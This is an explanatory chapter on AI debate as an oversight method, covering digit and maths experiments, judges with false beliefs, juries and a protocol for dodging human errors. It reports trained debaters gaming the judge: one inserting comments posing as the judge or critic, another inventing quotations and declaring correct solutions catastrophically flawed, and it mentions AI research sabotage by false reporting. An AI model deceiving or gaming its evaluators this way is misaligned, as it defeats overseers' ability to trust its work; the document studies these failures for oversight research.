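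## Digits and maths problems: measuring the verdict against a known answer

Handwritten digits and competition maths problems come with an answer key. Researchers can hide the key from the judge, run the debate and compare the verdict with the key. They can't count how often debates about contracts end in a false verdict, because nobody has an independent list of which contracts are correct.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

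The 2018 paper that proposed debate reports full results for one experiment. It uses MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, because the language models of the time could not hold a debate. The debaters see the whole image and the judge sees only the pixels they reveal, so the judge is weaker because it has less information, not because it reasons less well.

The judge is a neural network. Irving and colleagues first trained it to name a digit from a few non-black pixels picked at random, then froze it. Training the judge alongside the debaters would have brought the true labels into the game, and debate is supposed to work without them. The game itself is short:

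1. One debater names the true digit. The other, the liar, names a different one.
2. They take turns revealing one non-black pixel each, until the judge has four or six. They cannot lie about a pixel.
3. The judge gives every digit a score. The debater whose digit scores higher wins, and the other eight digits don't matter.

An untrained search program chose the debaters' moves. Before each move, it tried 10,000 continuations of the game, concentrating on the promising ones, and chose the move it had explored most. It could query the judge directly to get the exact result of each finished game. Its play was close to optimal but not perfect, because a typical image has about 150 non-black pixels and there are some ten trillion ways to reveal six of them in order, too many to search fully. An image counted as a win for honesty only if the true digit beat all nine wrong digits.

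| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, lie fixed in advance | Honest wins, lie can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The last column comes from a version in which the liar names no digit and wins if the judge makes any wrong guess. For example, the liar can start by making a 4 look like a 9, then switch to 7 if the honest debater's pixels rule out the 9. With four pixels and the honest debater moving first, the honest debater wins only 51.0 percent of the time, which is hardly better than the judge does with random pixels. Much of the benefit of debate in this experiment therefore depends on holding the liar to one claim. Alice lost the vacation debate on the same principle when she switched from Alaska to Hawaii.

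### A 4 that counts as a 9

Even with six pixels and a fixed lie, the liar wins on about 11 percent of the images. The judge's mistakes on random pixels are spread over many digits, but the successful lies cluster on 8 and 9. A 5 is particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because debaters may reveal only non-black pixels. Nearly every pixel in the strokes of a 4 could also belong to a 9. To refute the 9, the honest debater would have to show the black gap at the top, where a 9 would have ink, and the rules don't allow that.

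If the verdict defines the correct answer, "this is a 4" is then incorrect, and "this is a 9" is correct if it also beats the other eight digits. The experiment never set two false labels against each other, so on some images every digit may lose to another, leaving none correct. The correct digit would also depend on the number of pixels and on who starts. The honest debater wins 87.4 percent of the six-pixel games when moving first and 90.4 percent when moving second, so the order alone changes the result for at least three images in a hundred. Moving second is an advantage because the second player can use any plan that would win for the first player and ignore the pixel already played.

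But somebody wrote a 4, so the correct answer is 4 even if the debaters couldn't point to a gap that would rule out a 9. As with the prime count, the verdict is only evidence of the correct answer, though it is good evidence because it is right about nine times in ten.

A defender of the definition reading could reply that a debate isn't ideal if its rules forbid the winning argument. That seems fair, but the defender then needs a way to tell good rules from bad ones. Irving and colleagues could see the problem with the 8s and 9s because they could compare the verdicts with the true labels.

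### Debate error

Kovařík and Carey generalize this comparison. They judge a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. They measure this with the debate error introduced earlier, τ(q, o, w), which is the distance between the answer *o* that wins under optimal play and the truth about the question *q* in the world *w*.

A design is truth-promoting for a question if the error in the judge's verdict is zero in every possible world, whichever optimal strategies the debaters use. In the digit game, where a wrong label counts as an error of 1, the average error with six pixels is about 0.11.

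They study feature debate, a simplified relative of the pixel game, to see when the error is zero. The world is a list of features, and the question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Each debater reveals N features, one per turn, and always reports them truthfully, on the assumption that an opponent would point out a lie and the judge could check it. The panel with two switches, described earlier, was a feature debate with N = 1. As in that example, the judge never asks why a debater chose a statement.

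Suppose the question is whether all the doors in a building are locked. Each door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, and in fact all of them are locked, so the true answer is 1.

Debate succeeds when there are three doors and each debater can make three statements. If every door is locked, the "yes" side reveals this and the judge ends up certain, whatever the opponent says. If one door is unlocked, the "no" side reveals that and the judge becomes certain of the opposite answer. Kovařík and Carey prove more generally that a feature debate is truth-promoting if the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone.

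With ten doors and still three statements per side, debate fails badly. The "yes" side shows that three doors are locked, and the "no" side makes irrelevant statements about the color of the walls. The judge gives each of the other seven doors a 1/2 chance of being locked, so it gives "yes" a probability of (1/2)⁷, or about 0.008. That is the only optimal answer, and the debate error is 0.992. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one statement would be enough to prove "no" if a door were unlocked, while proving "yes" takes ten.

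The failure with ten doors is partly due to how this judge reads a debate. The "no" side knows the state of every door and had three chances to mention an unlocked one, so its choice to discuss the walls is excellent evidence that every door is locked. A more alert judge would notice this and need only one statement from the "no" side to get the right answer. The contract protocol uses the same idea, since Alice wins if Bob can't name a faulty passage.

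Debaters can also stall. The "no" side might reveal that one of the locks comes from a recalled batch, and the "yes" side then has to use a statement to reveal that the owner replaced it. Neither fact changes the answer, but the "yes" side has one fewer statement left for the doors. Kovařík and Carey show how to construct distractions that take several statements to answer.

Debate does better on questions where each statement is an independent piece of evidence, such as the pros and cons of buying a car. Such questions have a single optimal answer, and the speaking order doesn't matter because each side uses its strongest evidence. Suppose the odds start out even, one serious drawback divides them by 4, and five small advantages each double them. All the evidence together gives odds of 8 to 1 in favor, or 89 percent. The judge ends at 33 percent with one statement each, 67 percent with three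 each, and the correct 89 percent with five each. A short debate favors the side with one strong argument over the side with many weak ones, and the error disappears as the debate gets longer.

### Why a trained debate is not an ideal one

A program could come close to optimal play on digits because each move was a choice among roughly 150 pixels. In ordinary language, a debater chooses among everything they could say. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, treat a reply of n bits as one of 2ⁿ possible moves, where n can be in the hundreds or thousands. No computer can list and compare that many moves.

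The question is therefore what players can learn by playing repeatedly. A player's regret after T rounds is the amount it would have gained by playing the best single move every time instead of the moves it chose. If both players' average regret shrinks towards zero, their overall pattern of play approaches an equilibrium. Always choosing the best reply to the opponent's past moves doesn't achieve this efficiently, but adding random noise before choosing the best reply does, and keeps total regret proportional to √(T log N), where N is the number of possible moves. For statements of 1,000 bits, getting average regret down to one percentage point would take around seven million rounds, ignoring constant factors. That is far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but the result assumes that an oracle finds the best reply among all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible statements in every round.

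Training a language model involves no such oracle. The model produces a few statements, the judge scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A trained debater can therefore miss arguments that would have won, whether sound or deceptive, so better debaters could move the verdict closer to the truth or further from it.

It also limits what experiments can show about the definition, which requires that some statement win against every reply. A trained debater can prove that a winning reply exists by finding one, but if it fails, one may still exist that training didn't find.

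### Training a model on maths problems

Kenton and colleagues measured how debate training changes a model's answers. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both debaters, and the judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is not trained. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high school students. On its own, the judge solves about 67 percent of the held-out problems. The debater model starts slightly below that rate and soon exceeds it.

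They compared four ways of rewarding Alice, who writes the solutions:

- A: the judge reads Alice's solution and decides whether her final answer is right. As in consultancy, a common comparison condition in debate experiments, nobody argues back.
- AB: Bob first writes a critique of the solution. If Alice earns r, Bob earns 1 − r.
- ABA: Alice also writes a rebuttal to Bob's critique.
- Answer key: a program compares her final answer with the true one, and there is no judge.

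They track the judge's accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Let TP and FP be the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge who guesses has an MCC of about 0. The MCC is more informative than the share of correct rulings, which can stay high when most solutions are right and the judge accepts nearly all of them. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts 70 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones rules correctly 85 percent of the time and has an MCC of 0.58. If Alice learns to fool this judge into accepting everything except one wrong solution, 76 percent of the rulings are still correct, but the MCC drops to 0.17.

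Something like this happened without a critic. The judge's MCC fell steadily, and Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then declined. She had learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or Bob. About 90 percent of her solutions contained such comments 30 percent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

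With Bob in the game, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held at its peak. That peak was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without debate and 77.3 percent with the answer key, so debate recovered about 45 percent of the difference between the other two. The gain is small, but Kenton and colleagues put more weight on how it lasted. Accuracy without debate later declines, and nobody would know when to stop training without an answer key.

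At its peak, the debate-trained model still gets about 25 percent of the problems wrong, but the model trained with the answer key also gets nearly 23 percent wrong, so the judge's verdicts account for at most the 2.6-point difference. Some of that difference may come from Alice training more slowly, since half of each batch went to Bob. The answer-key figure also comes from a single run.

There is some evidence that the truth is easier to defend. In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, sometimes with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, she stopped following the instruction, solved the problems and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Kenton and colleagues suspect this was the easier way to win, but they describe the test as relatively mild.

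The researchers also checked whether the debaters were still improving, by playing each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice seems to have stopped improving about 40 percent of the way through training and Bob after about 25 percent. This could mean that they had reached optimal play or that both had got stuck.

### A critic who always wins

Without the 150-word limit described earlier, Bob won on almost every problem, and Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the work that Alice's accuracy collapsed. Even within the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters to insist that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. He did this even when he was instructed to confirm correct solutions, because he was rewarded more when the judge rejected them.

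The researchers don't regard Bob's dishonesty as a malfunction in itself, because they keep only Alice's solution after training, and Bob's job is to attack it as hard as he can, whether or not it is correct. But the word limit may stop him from explaining a subtle error, and the judge would then miss it.

The runs without a word limit are a bigger problem for the definition. An answer counts as correct only if it survives every possible reply, and Bob found winning replies to almost every solution, right or wrong. Perhaps Alice could have written solutions that even this Bob couldn't defeat. If she couldn't, the definition implies that those problems had no correct answer without the 150-word limit on Bob.

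Bob became bolder when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often accepted them. When Alice could reply, training with the weakened judge brought her to nearly the accuracy she reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal. Adding a rebuttal had made no difference with the standard judge.

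Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on maths problems with a weaker judge. The accuracy of the solutions rose there too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the exploitation got worse during training. One difference is that Wells and colleagues' model had already largely mastered its easier problems. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted how much it could reason.

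Solutions can improve while the judge gets worse. Suppose a critic persuades the judge to reject 90 percent of right solutions and 99 percent of wrong ones. Most rulings on right solutions are then false, but a right solution still earns ten times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training still favors right solutions. Because a verdict can be useful for training even when it would be a very poor definition of the correct answer, rising accuracy alone is weak support for treating it as that definition.

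### Searching for the strongest critique

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found a way to search for strong arguments without training anyone. In a 2026 experiment, its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged the results. If J(a, c) is the judge's confidence in solution *a* after reading critique *c*, ideal debaters who make one statement each would arrive at the solution that achieves

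max over a, min over c of J(a, c)

The solution that survives its strongest critique is also the verdict after ideal debate when each side can only choose statements from a list. In practice, the researchers mostly calculated what would happen if each side chose the best of ten statements.

On programming problems, choosing the solution the judge liked best made the answers less accurate, although the judge approved of them more often. Adding a critique reversed this. Choosing the strongest critique instead of an ordinary one made no detectable difference, but the main experiment covered only 28 problems and could easily have missed a small effect. Rebuttals helped on programming and visual puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs.

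This is closer to the 2018 tree search than training is, because the list of statements is short enough to search properly. But the list contains only statements the model was fairly likely to write. An odd phrase that reliably fools the judge would probably never appear among 50 samples, even though an ideal debater would use it every time. The researchers mention a related concern that full training might select tricks that work on every question.

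### When the judge ignores a good objection

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, study how judges use a critique, also without training any models. One model proposes a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic of the same strength agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic. The score is macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores poorly.

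The critic raised this score by about 14 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and had no clear effect on the other two. (One of the gains shrank from 14 points to 7 when the judge got simpler instructions.) Most of the improvement came from judges who stopped accepting wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions:

- The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.
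- The judge has to treat what the critic says as a claim to check, and not as testimony to summarize.

In one of the pairs that didn't benefit, the judge checked the solution itself in 67 to 82 percent of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with a critic. Both conditions failed in both of these pairs, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

An earlier version of a forum post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes a success and a failure. In the success, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The program rejected a request only if s was less than n. The judge tested it on the examples provided and accepted it. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, so a tree with three nodes needs a sum of at least 5 and can't have a sum of 3. The judge worked through that case, saw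 the program fail and rejected it.

In the failure, the program gave a wrong result when n was 0, and the critic said so. The judge drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for n = 0 that wasn't in the program, and confidently dismissed the objection. The verdict was false even though the critic's decisive argument was true and easy to check. An ideal critic might have found wording that this judge would accept, but nothing guarantees that such wording exists.

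Judges can also follow a critic too readily. In the June 2026 version of the post, for one pair that benefited from debate, the judge's recall (the share of a given class that it catches) on programming problems was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably err more often on hard problems, which would explain part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was largely accepting the critic's opinion without scrutiny. Deferring in this way works as long as the critic is free to agree with a correct solution, but it would work much less well with a critic who, like Kenton and colleagues' Bob, is rewarded only for getting solutions rejected.

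The updated post also adds maths problems, where one-sided argument could be worse than none. For one pair of models, the judge scored 0.750 when it saw the solution without any argument, 0.746 with a full debate and 0.682 when only the proposer argued. Maths problems graded by their final answer have another weakness as a test of debate, because Elasky and colleagues found that models often reach the right answer through nonsensical steps. A critic can therefore expose a real flaw in the reasoning without showing that the answer is wrong.

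Kenton and colleagues tested more directly whether a debater can get a judge to accept the truth. They froze Alice and trained Bob with the answer key. Bob learned to classify Alice's answers reasonably well when he was rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when he was rewarded for getting the judge to classify them correctly. The researchers don't know why he had trouble persuading the judge. They suggest that the judge's rulings may be too noisy to learn from, or that its initial judgment may be too hard to change.

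## Judges who begin with a false belief

A judge who can't solve a competition maths problem usually has no opinion about the answer beforehand, but on many other questions people do have opinions, some of them false. If two judges with different opinions would endorse different answers after the same ideal debate, the definition has to specify whose endorsement makes an answer correct.

### Did supersonic airliners exist?

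Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgments from people to test whether debate can correct a false belief. They chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, pictures of black holes and supersonic aircraft. For each topic they wrote a true and a false general statement, for example that humans have, or haven't, built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound.

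Each topic also has ten narrower questions, each with a true and a false answer. One is about American policy in the 1970s. The true answer is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false answer is that the government paid for exploratory research and lost interest after concluding that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to choose the false answer.

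Each participant in the main experiment went through four steps:

1. Choose one of the two general statements.
2. Choose one of the two answers to the narrower question, and give a confidence from 0 to 100.
3. Read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned one of the answers, with three turns of up to 100 words per side.
4. Choose an answer again, with a new confidence.

The researchers sorted participants by the general statement they chose, rather than planting beliefs in them. Where one group was too large, the researchers removed some of its responses at random. The debaters never learned what the judge believed. In the consultancy condition, a single copy of Claude argued for an assigned answer while the judge asked questions.

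| Judges | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, began with the true general view | 47 | 29 | 33 |
| Debate, began with the false general view | 45 | 9 | 20 |
| Debate, all | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) |

After debate, 19 judges switched from the false answer to the true one and 4 switched the other way. These were 35 percent of the judges who began wrong and 11 percent of those who began right, and the gain in accuracy is statistically significant (p = .028). Guessing again might also have improved accuracy, because the group started below 50 percent, but then the same share of right and wrong judges would have switched. After consultancy, 18 judges switched to the false answer and 16 to the true one, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

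The final accuracy of 57.6 percent is less impressive than the gain. With 92 judges, guessing could still have produced that result, and the nine-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance. After the debate, 39 of the 92 judges (42 percent) still endorsed the false answer, including 25 of the 45 (56 percent) who began with the false general view.

Some of those 39 may have been partly right. The researchers wrote the statements, and no expert in the subjects checked them. The American government paid Boeing to develop a supersonic airliner before Congress cut off the money in 1971, so the "false" answer about the 1970s is at least partly true. The debater defending the true answer to that question argued that a ban in 1973 had constrained a functioning market, although it also said that Concorde, the British-French airliner, did not begin commercial service until 1976.

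### Which judge is the judge?

The judges in this experiment read short debates between untrained debaters, so their rulings aren't verdicts after ideal debate. An ideal honest debater would know what each judge believed and address it directly. But an ideal liar would also know these beliefs, and the definition doesn't guarantee that the two groups of judges would agree.

Suppose two judges still disagree, after ideal debate, about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights. If each judge's verdict defines the correct answer for that judge, then the claim is correct for one and incorrect for the other, although both are talking about the same government in the same decade.

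Letting the majority decide makes the correct answer depend on who gets recruited. The 57.6 percent comes from a sample with about as many judges on each side. If the two groups keep their final accuracies of 70.2 and 44.4 percent but a share *e* of the judges starts with the false general view, overall accuracy is

0.702 × (1 − *e*) + 0.444 × *e*

which falls below one half once *e* exceeds about 78 percent. In a population where four people in five think supersonic aircraft never flew, most judges would endorse the false answer even after reading the debate.

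Defining the correct answer separately for each judge suits some questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, point out that when a deployed system answers a user's question, it has to resolve ambiguities using the user's situation, reasons for asking, and values. A debate about where to vacation, for example, should end differently for a traveler who hates heat. But the judge who supplies those values also supplies the belief that Concorde never flew, and H, the function that turns a transcript into a ruling, doesn't separate the two. To say that the ruling should reflect the values but not the false belief, one needs a way to tell that the belief is false.

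Carro and colleagues also asked 89 other judges about a question other than the one they had seen debated. After the debate about American policy, for instance, they might ask a judge whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a failed test flight. Accuracy was 50.6 percent on the debated question before the debate and 58.4 percent on the new question after it. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value is 1.0, so the test gives no evidence of better-than-chance accuracy. Carro and colleagues nevertheless think the benefit transfers, because 58.4 percent is close to the 57.6 percent in the main experiment. The uncertainty on that difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so this is weak support.

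Poor transfer between debates would be awkward for the definition, because the definition applies to one question at a time. A judge could accept after one debate that a ban was imposed on an existing market of supersonic airliners, and accept after another that a failed test flight had shown no such airliner could be built. The definition would count both answers as correct even though they contradict each other.

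### Beliefs that debate has to overcome

The first experiments with human judges mostly avoided questions on which the judges had prior beliefs. Michael and colleagues asked about a text that the judge couldn't see, and found that debate beat consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found the same with AI debaters, also on reading comprehension. When the researchers kept only rulings made with at least 75 percent confidence, 65 percent of the questions remained and the judges were right on 94 percent of them.

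In Carro and colleagues' study, judges who reported at least 75 percent confidence after a debate were right only 74 percent of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information and less when the judge has to revise a belief. A reader who has never seen a story can learn a lot from quotations and has few beliefs about it to revise.

Judges probably hold stronger beliefs about controversial topics. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports debates about claims on COVID-19 and climate change, with judges who held either mainstream or skeptical views. The debaters were two copies of GPT-4o that could cite reference sources, and the judge could question them after each of three rounds. Judges did 4 to 10 percentage points better with debate than with consultancy. Mainstream judges gained up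 to 15.2 points on COVID-19 claims and skeptical judges 4.7.

The result was reversed in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where the judges who began with the false view gained 24 points and the others gained 9. One explanation is that almost nobody has strong feelings about exascale computing, whereas people who doubt the mainstream account of the pandemic have often heard the other side's arguments and rejected them. The judges who began with the false view also had more room to improve. How far a debate moves someone depends on the history of their opinion as well as on the arguments.

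### Amplifying what the judge already has

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier. Debate makes a biased judge less biased if the judge is willing to adjust when someone points out the bias. If the judge instead welcomes any statement that supports the bias, debaters are rewarded for supplying more of them, and the best debater for that judge might be "quite malicious". This suggests that debate would work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for judges below it, though the paper calls this only an intuition. The region between success and failure could be very large, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them.

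Carro and colleagues' results with AI judges provide some support. Unlike the human judges, the AI judges received their beliefs from the researchers, in their initial instructions. When Claude Sonnet 4 was given the true general view, reading the debates raised its accuracy from 91 to 93 percent. When it was given the false view, reading them lowered its accuracy from 13 to 8 percent. With the false view, GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell, from 17 to 6 percent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4 to 20 percent.

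These numbers may partly measure obedience to the instructions, which told each model to answer authentically from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model could reasonably give more weight to the first part. Results were also mixed when no belief was assigned. Accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent for GPT-5.2, fell from 85 to 79 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 (a drop that could be due to chance), and fell from 72 to 48 percent for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but still able to evaluate their arguments.

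People who began with the false view fit the amplifier model less well, since they moved towards the truth rather than away from it. But the threshold model describes optimal play, and nobody had trained these debaters to win. A liar who knew that the judge doubted supersonic flight could have built the whole case on that doubt.

If the threshold exists, the obvious response is to find judges above it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* expresses hope for "superjudges", by analogy with superforecasters, amateurs who consistently predicted world events better than many professionals. Testing candidates on questions with known answers and keeping the best is a sensible way to improve the evidence, provided that judging skill carries over to questions nobody can check. But it makes no sense if the judge's verdict defines the correct answer, because then no judge can be better or worse at finding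 that answer.

### Juries

Another response is to use several judges. Carro and colleagues later put judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes, giving more weight to confident votes. The share of groups that chose the true answer rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it, the best result of any arrangement with human judges. Counting all votes equally gave 62.5 percent.

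The advantage over a single judge disappears, however, where it would matter most.

| Groups, confidence-weighted votes | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Most members began with the true general view | 26 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Most members began with the false general view | 7 of 36 | 16 of 36 |

Twenty of the 36 groups with a misinformed majority (56 percent) still endorsed the false answer, the same share as among the individual judges who began with the false view.

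This is roughly what Condorcet's jury theorem predicts. If each of three judges is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, their majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is 78 percent for *p* = 0.70 and about 41 percent for *p* = 0.44. With 101 judges, the figures are over 99.9 percent and about 11 percent. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) describes the theorem as resting "on a knife's edge", because a population whose members are even slightly less accurate than a coin toss gets closer to always being wrong as it grows.

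Real judges aren't independent, and judges who share a misconception are less independent than most. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win. According to Carro and colleagues, they also argue that a diverse jury may reduce this danger, but a jury with shared biases won't. Carro and colleagues' own results fit that prediction. Enlarging an AI panel from three to seven copies of the same model didn't significantly improve the vote.

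Discussion among judges can make matters worse. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the instructions gave two members one general view and the third the opposite view. The members read the debate and then discussed it. A lone member with the right answer gave it up in 25.8 percent of cases, while a lone member with the wrong answer gave it up in 17.7 percent. The lone members who were right had also been more confident than those who were wrong. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 percent.

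This could mean that the wrong view was more persuasive, or that the models with the false belief followed their instructions more faithfully. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and gave them different personas. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. The pattern was also found only in AI panels. Among people, discussion after the debate barely changed accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent.

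If the judge's verdict is evidence of the correct answer, a jury is more reliable than a single judge when its members make different mistakes, and we can test whether they do. If the verdict defines the correct answer, replacing the judge with a jury changes which answers are correct. We then have no reason to prefer a diverse jury to three people who all think Concorde was a hoax, unless we already accept that the hoax theory is false.

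### Good human input as a premise

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 plan, has to address this problem because it tries to set out everything a company would need to show before relying on a system trained by debate. The system does AI research inside the company and might sabotage that work, for instance by reporting false results. The plan's hypothesis that M(H) gives mostly true answers depends on the people whose judgments go into M(H).

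The sketch breaks "good human input" into two claims:

- The human judgments have bounded systematic error with respect to reality.
- A model that stands in for those humans has bounded systematic error with respect to their judgments.

These claims cover only systematic error because random error should average out over many training examples. If nine raters each press the wrong button at random 20 percent of the time, their majority is wrong only about 2 percent of the time. But adding more raters won't correct a false belief that they all share, such as the belief that nobody has ever built a working quantum computer.

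The main worry about the model standing in for people is that it might deliberately misrepresent what they would say, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. To check the human judgments, the sketch suggests trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare rulings with known answers. It adds that success there may not carry over to questions without known answers, where researchers could only check whether rulings look reasonable and avoid known biases. No one knows how low the error has to be.

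The plan excludes questions that call for value judgments, partly because people should be less biased on other questions. It still expects good human input to be among the hardest parts of the argument to establish. *Cognitive Science*, UK AISI's research agenda on human supervision, lists confidence weighting, pooling of raters and discussion before rating as possible improvements. Like the evidence reading, the agenda assumes that outputs have a quality that is knowable in theory even if raters can't see it.

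### Letting Bob overrule the human

The safety case also mentions letting debaters block claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), published a few days later, describes a way to do something similar when nobody knows where the errors are.

The starting assumption is that H, the human oracle, gives a wrong answer to at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ. As before, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her, but Bob now also marks a set of questions in advance, which may make up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate would put a marked question to a person, Bob replaces the person's answer with any answer he likes.

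Bob will use this power to overrule good judgments as well as bad ones, but the rule still protects against error. If H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, Bob could choose to overrule H on exactly those questions and correct the errors. An argument that beats every choice of overrulings also beats that one, so it would have won before a judge who made no mistakes. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when some argument for her statement survives every set of errors on at most a fraction ε of questions.

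For example, suppose a debate could put 40 small questions to a person, each about whether a certain document is genuine. If the questions are all equally likely under μ and ε is 0.05, Bob can overrule two answers.

| Alice's claim | Her support | Person accepts | Left after Bob | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Boeing supersonic airliner carried paying passengers (false) | 1 forged ticket | 1 | 0 | Fails |
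| Concorde carried paying passengers (true) | 1 genuine photograph | 1 | 0 | Fails |
| The same true claim | 5 genuine records, of which she needs 3 | 5 | 3 | Stands |
| The same true claim | The same 5 records | 4 | 2 | Fails |

In the top row, the person has mistaken a forged ticket for a real one, and Alice would have won with it under the ordinary rules. The new rule stops her, but it also rejects a true claim that rests on a single good photograph. Five records are enough to survive two overrulings. But if the person wrongly rejects one of the five, Bob can overrule two more and leave Alice one record short.

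The rule favors claims that have more support than they need, as did the protocol of Li and colleagues, which made debaters lose for relying on bare majorities. Unlike the original definition, the rule can leave a question without an answer. If Alice tried to establish that Concorde never carried paying passengers, she would also fail, so with only one photograph available, neither the claim nor its denial would be established.

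Whether this repairs the evidence or creates a new definition depends on what "wrong" means. Irving assumes that H is wrong about some questions, which makes sense only if there is a right answer that H missed. If the judge's verdict is treated as evidence of that answer, the protocol is a safeguard that gives up some true answers to reject false ones. The surviving answers could also be adopted as a definition of correctness, but that would be a different definition, under which the correct answers would change whenever ε changed.

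The set of marked questions is usually far too large to write down, so Irving proposes that a copy of Bob stand in for it:

1. Show Bob the question under debate and save a snapshot of him. Irving calls the snapshot Cliff.
2. Draw questions at random from μ and ask Cliff which answers he would overrule, to check that he doesn't do it too often.
3. Let Alice and Bob debate. When they reach a question for the person, ask Cliff whether to overrule the answer, and reset him to the snapshot each time.
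4. If Cliff would overrule it, Bob supplies the answer. Otherwise the person's answer counts.

The resets keep Cliff from adapting his choices to the course of the debate. They also require him to work out a good strategy for every branch of the argument before the debate starts, which Irving says could be very hard. The protocol's guarantees are also less clear when the debaters have limited computing power, since they can only use sets of questions that they can describe efficiently.

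### Who can measure ε?

In a comment under the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone would decide what ε should be. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify. But measuring how often people are wrong requires knowing the right answers, and there is no independent source of these for many questions one would want to ask them.

Irving replied that there are roughly two options. The first is to compare ordinary answers with more accurate ones, which can sometimes be obtained with more effort, for instance by giving a team with more expertise more time. If μ is known, which he said is hard, this comparison gives some idea of ε. The second is to raise ε until it stops the AI from making progress on its task, and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing".

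Comparing ordinary judges with a better team measures how often the two disagree. If experts and ordinary judges are both too optimistic about a new safety scheme, their shared mistake counts as agreement and the estimate of ε is too low. Setting ε by what the system can tolerate doesn't measure human error. The guarantee still applies if people are wrong no more often than ε, but nobody has checked whether that condition is met.

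The same difficulty affects AI judges. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking that the critic classifies answers better than the judge does before anyone uses debate to label answers in a new area. This check also requires known answers.

Dai also raised a problem that would remain even if ε were known. Suppose the person is replaced with an oracle that always says correctly whether a given computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. Very few of all possible programs are relevant to that one, so Bob can mark all the relevant ones and stay far below ε. Alice then gets no help from the oracle, even though it is perfect, and can win only if she can prove the answer herself. Irving's reply doesn't address this case.

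Something similar would happen with people. If one in a million questions that people normally answer is about supersonic aircraft, and ε is one in a thousand, Bob can overrule every human judgment about supersonic aircraft. No amount of evidence about Concorde would be enough unless Alice could build her case from judgments about something else.

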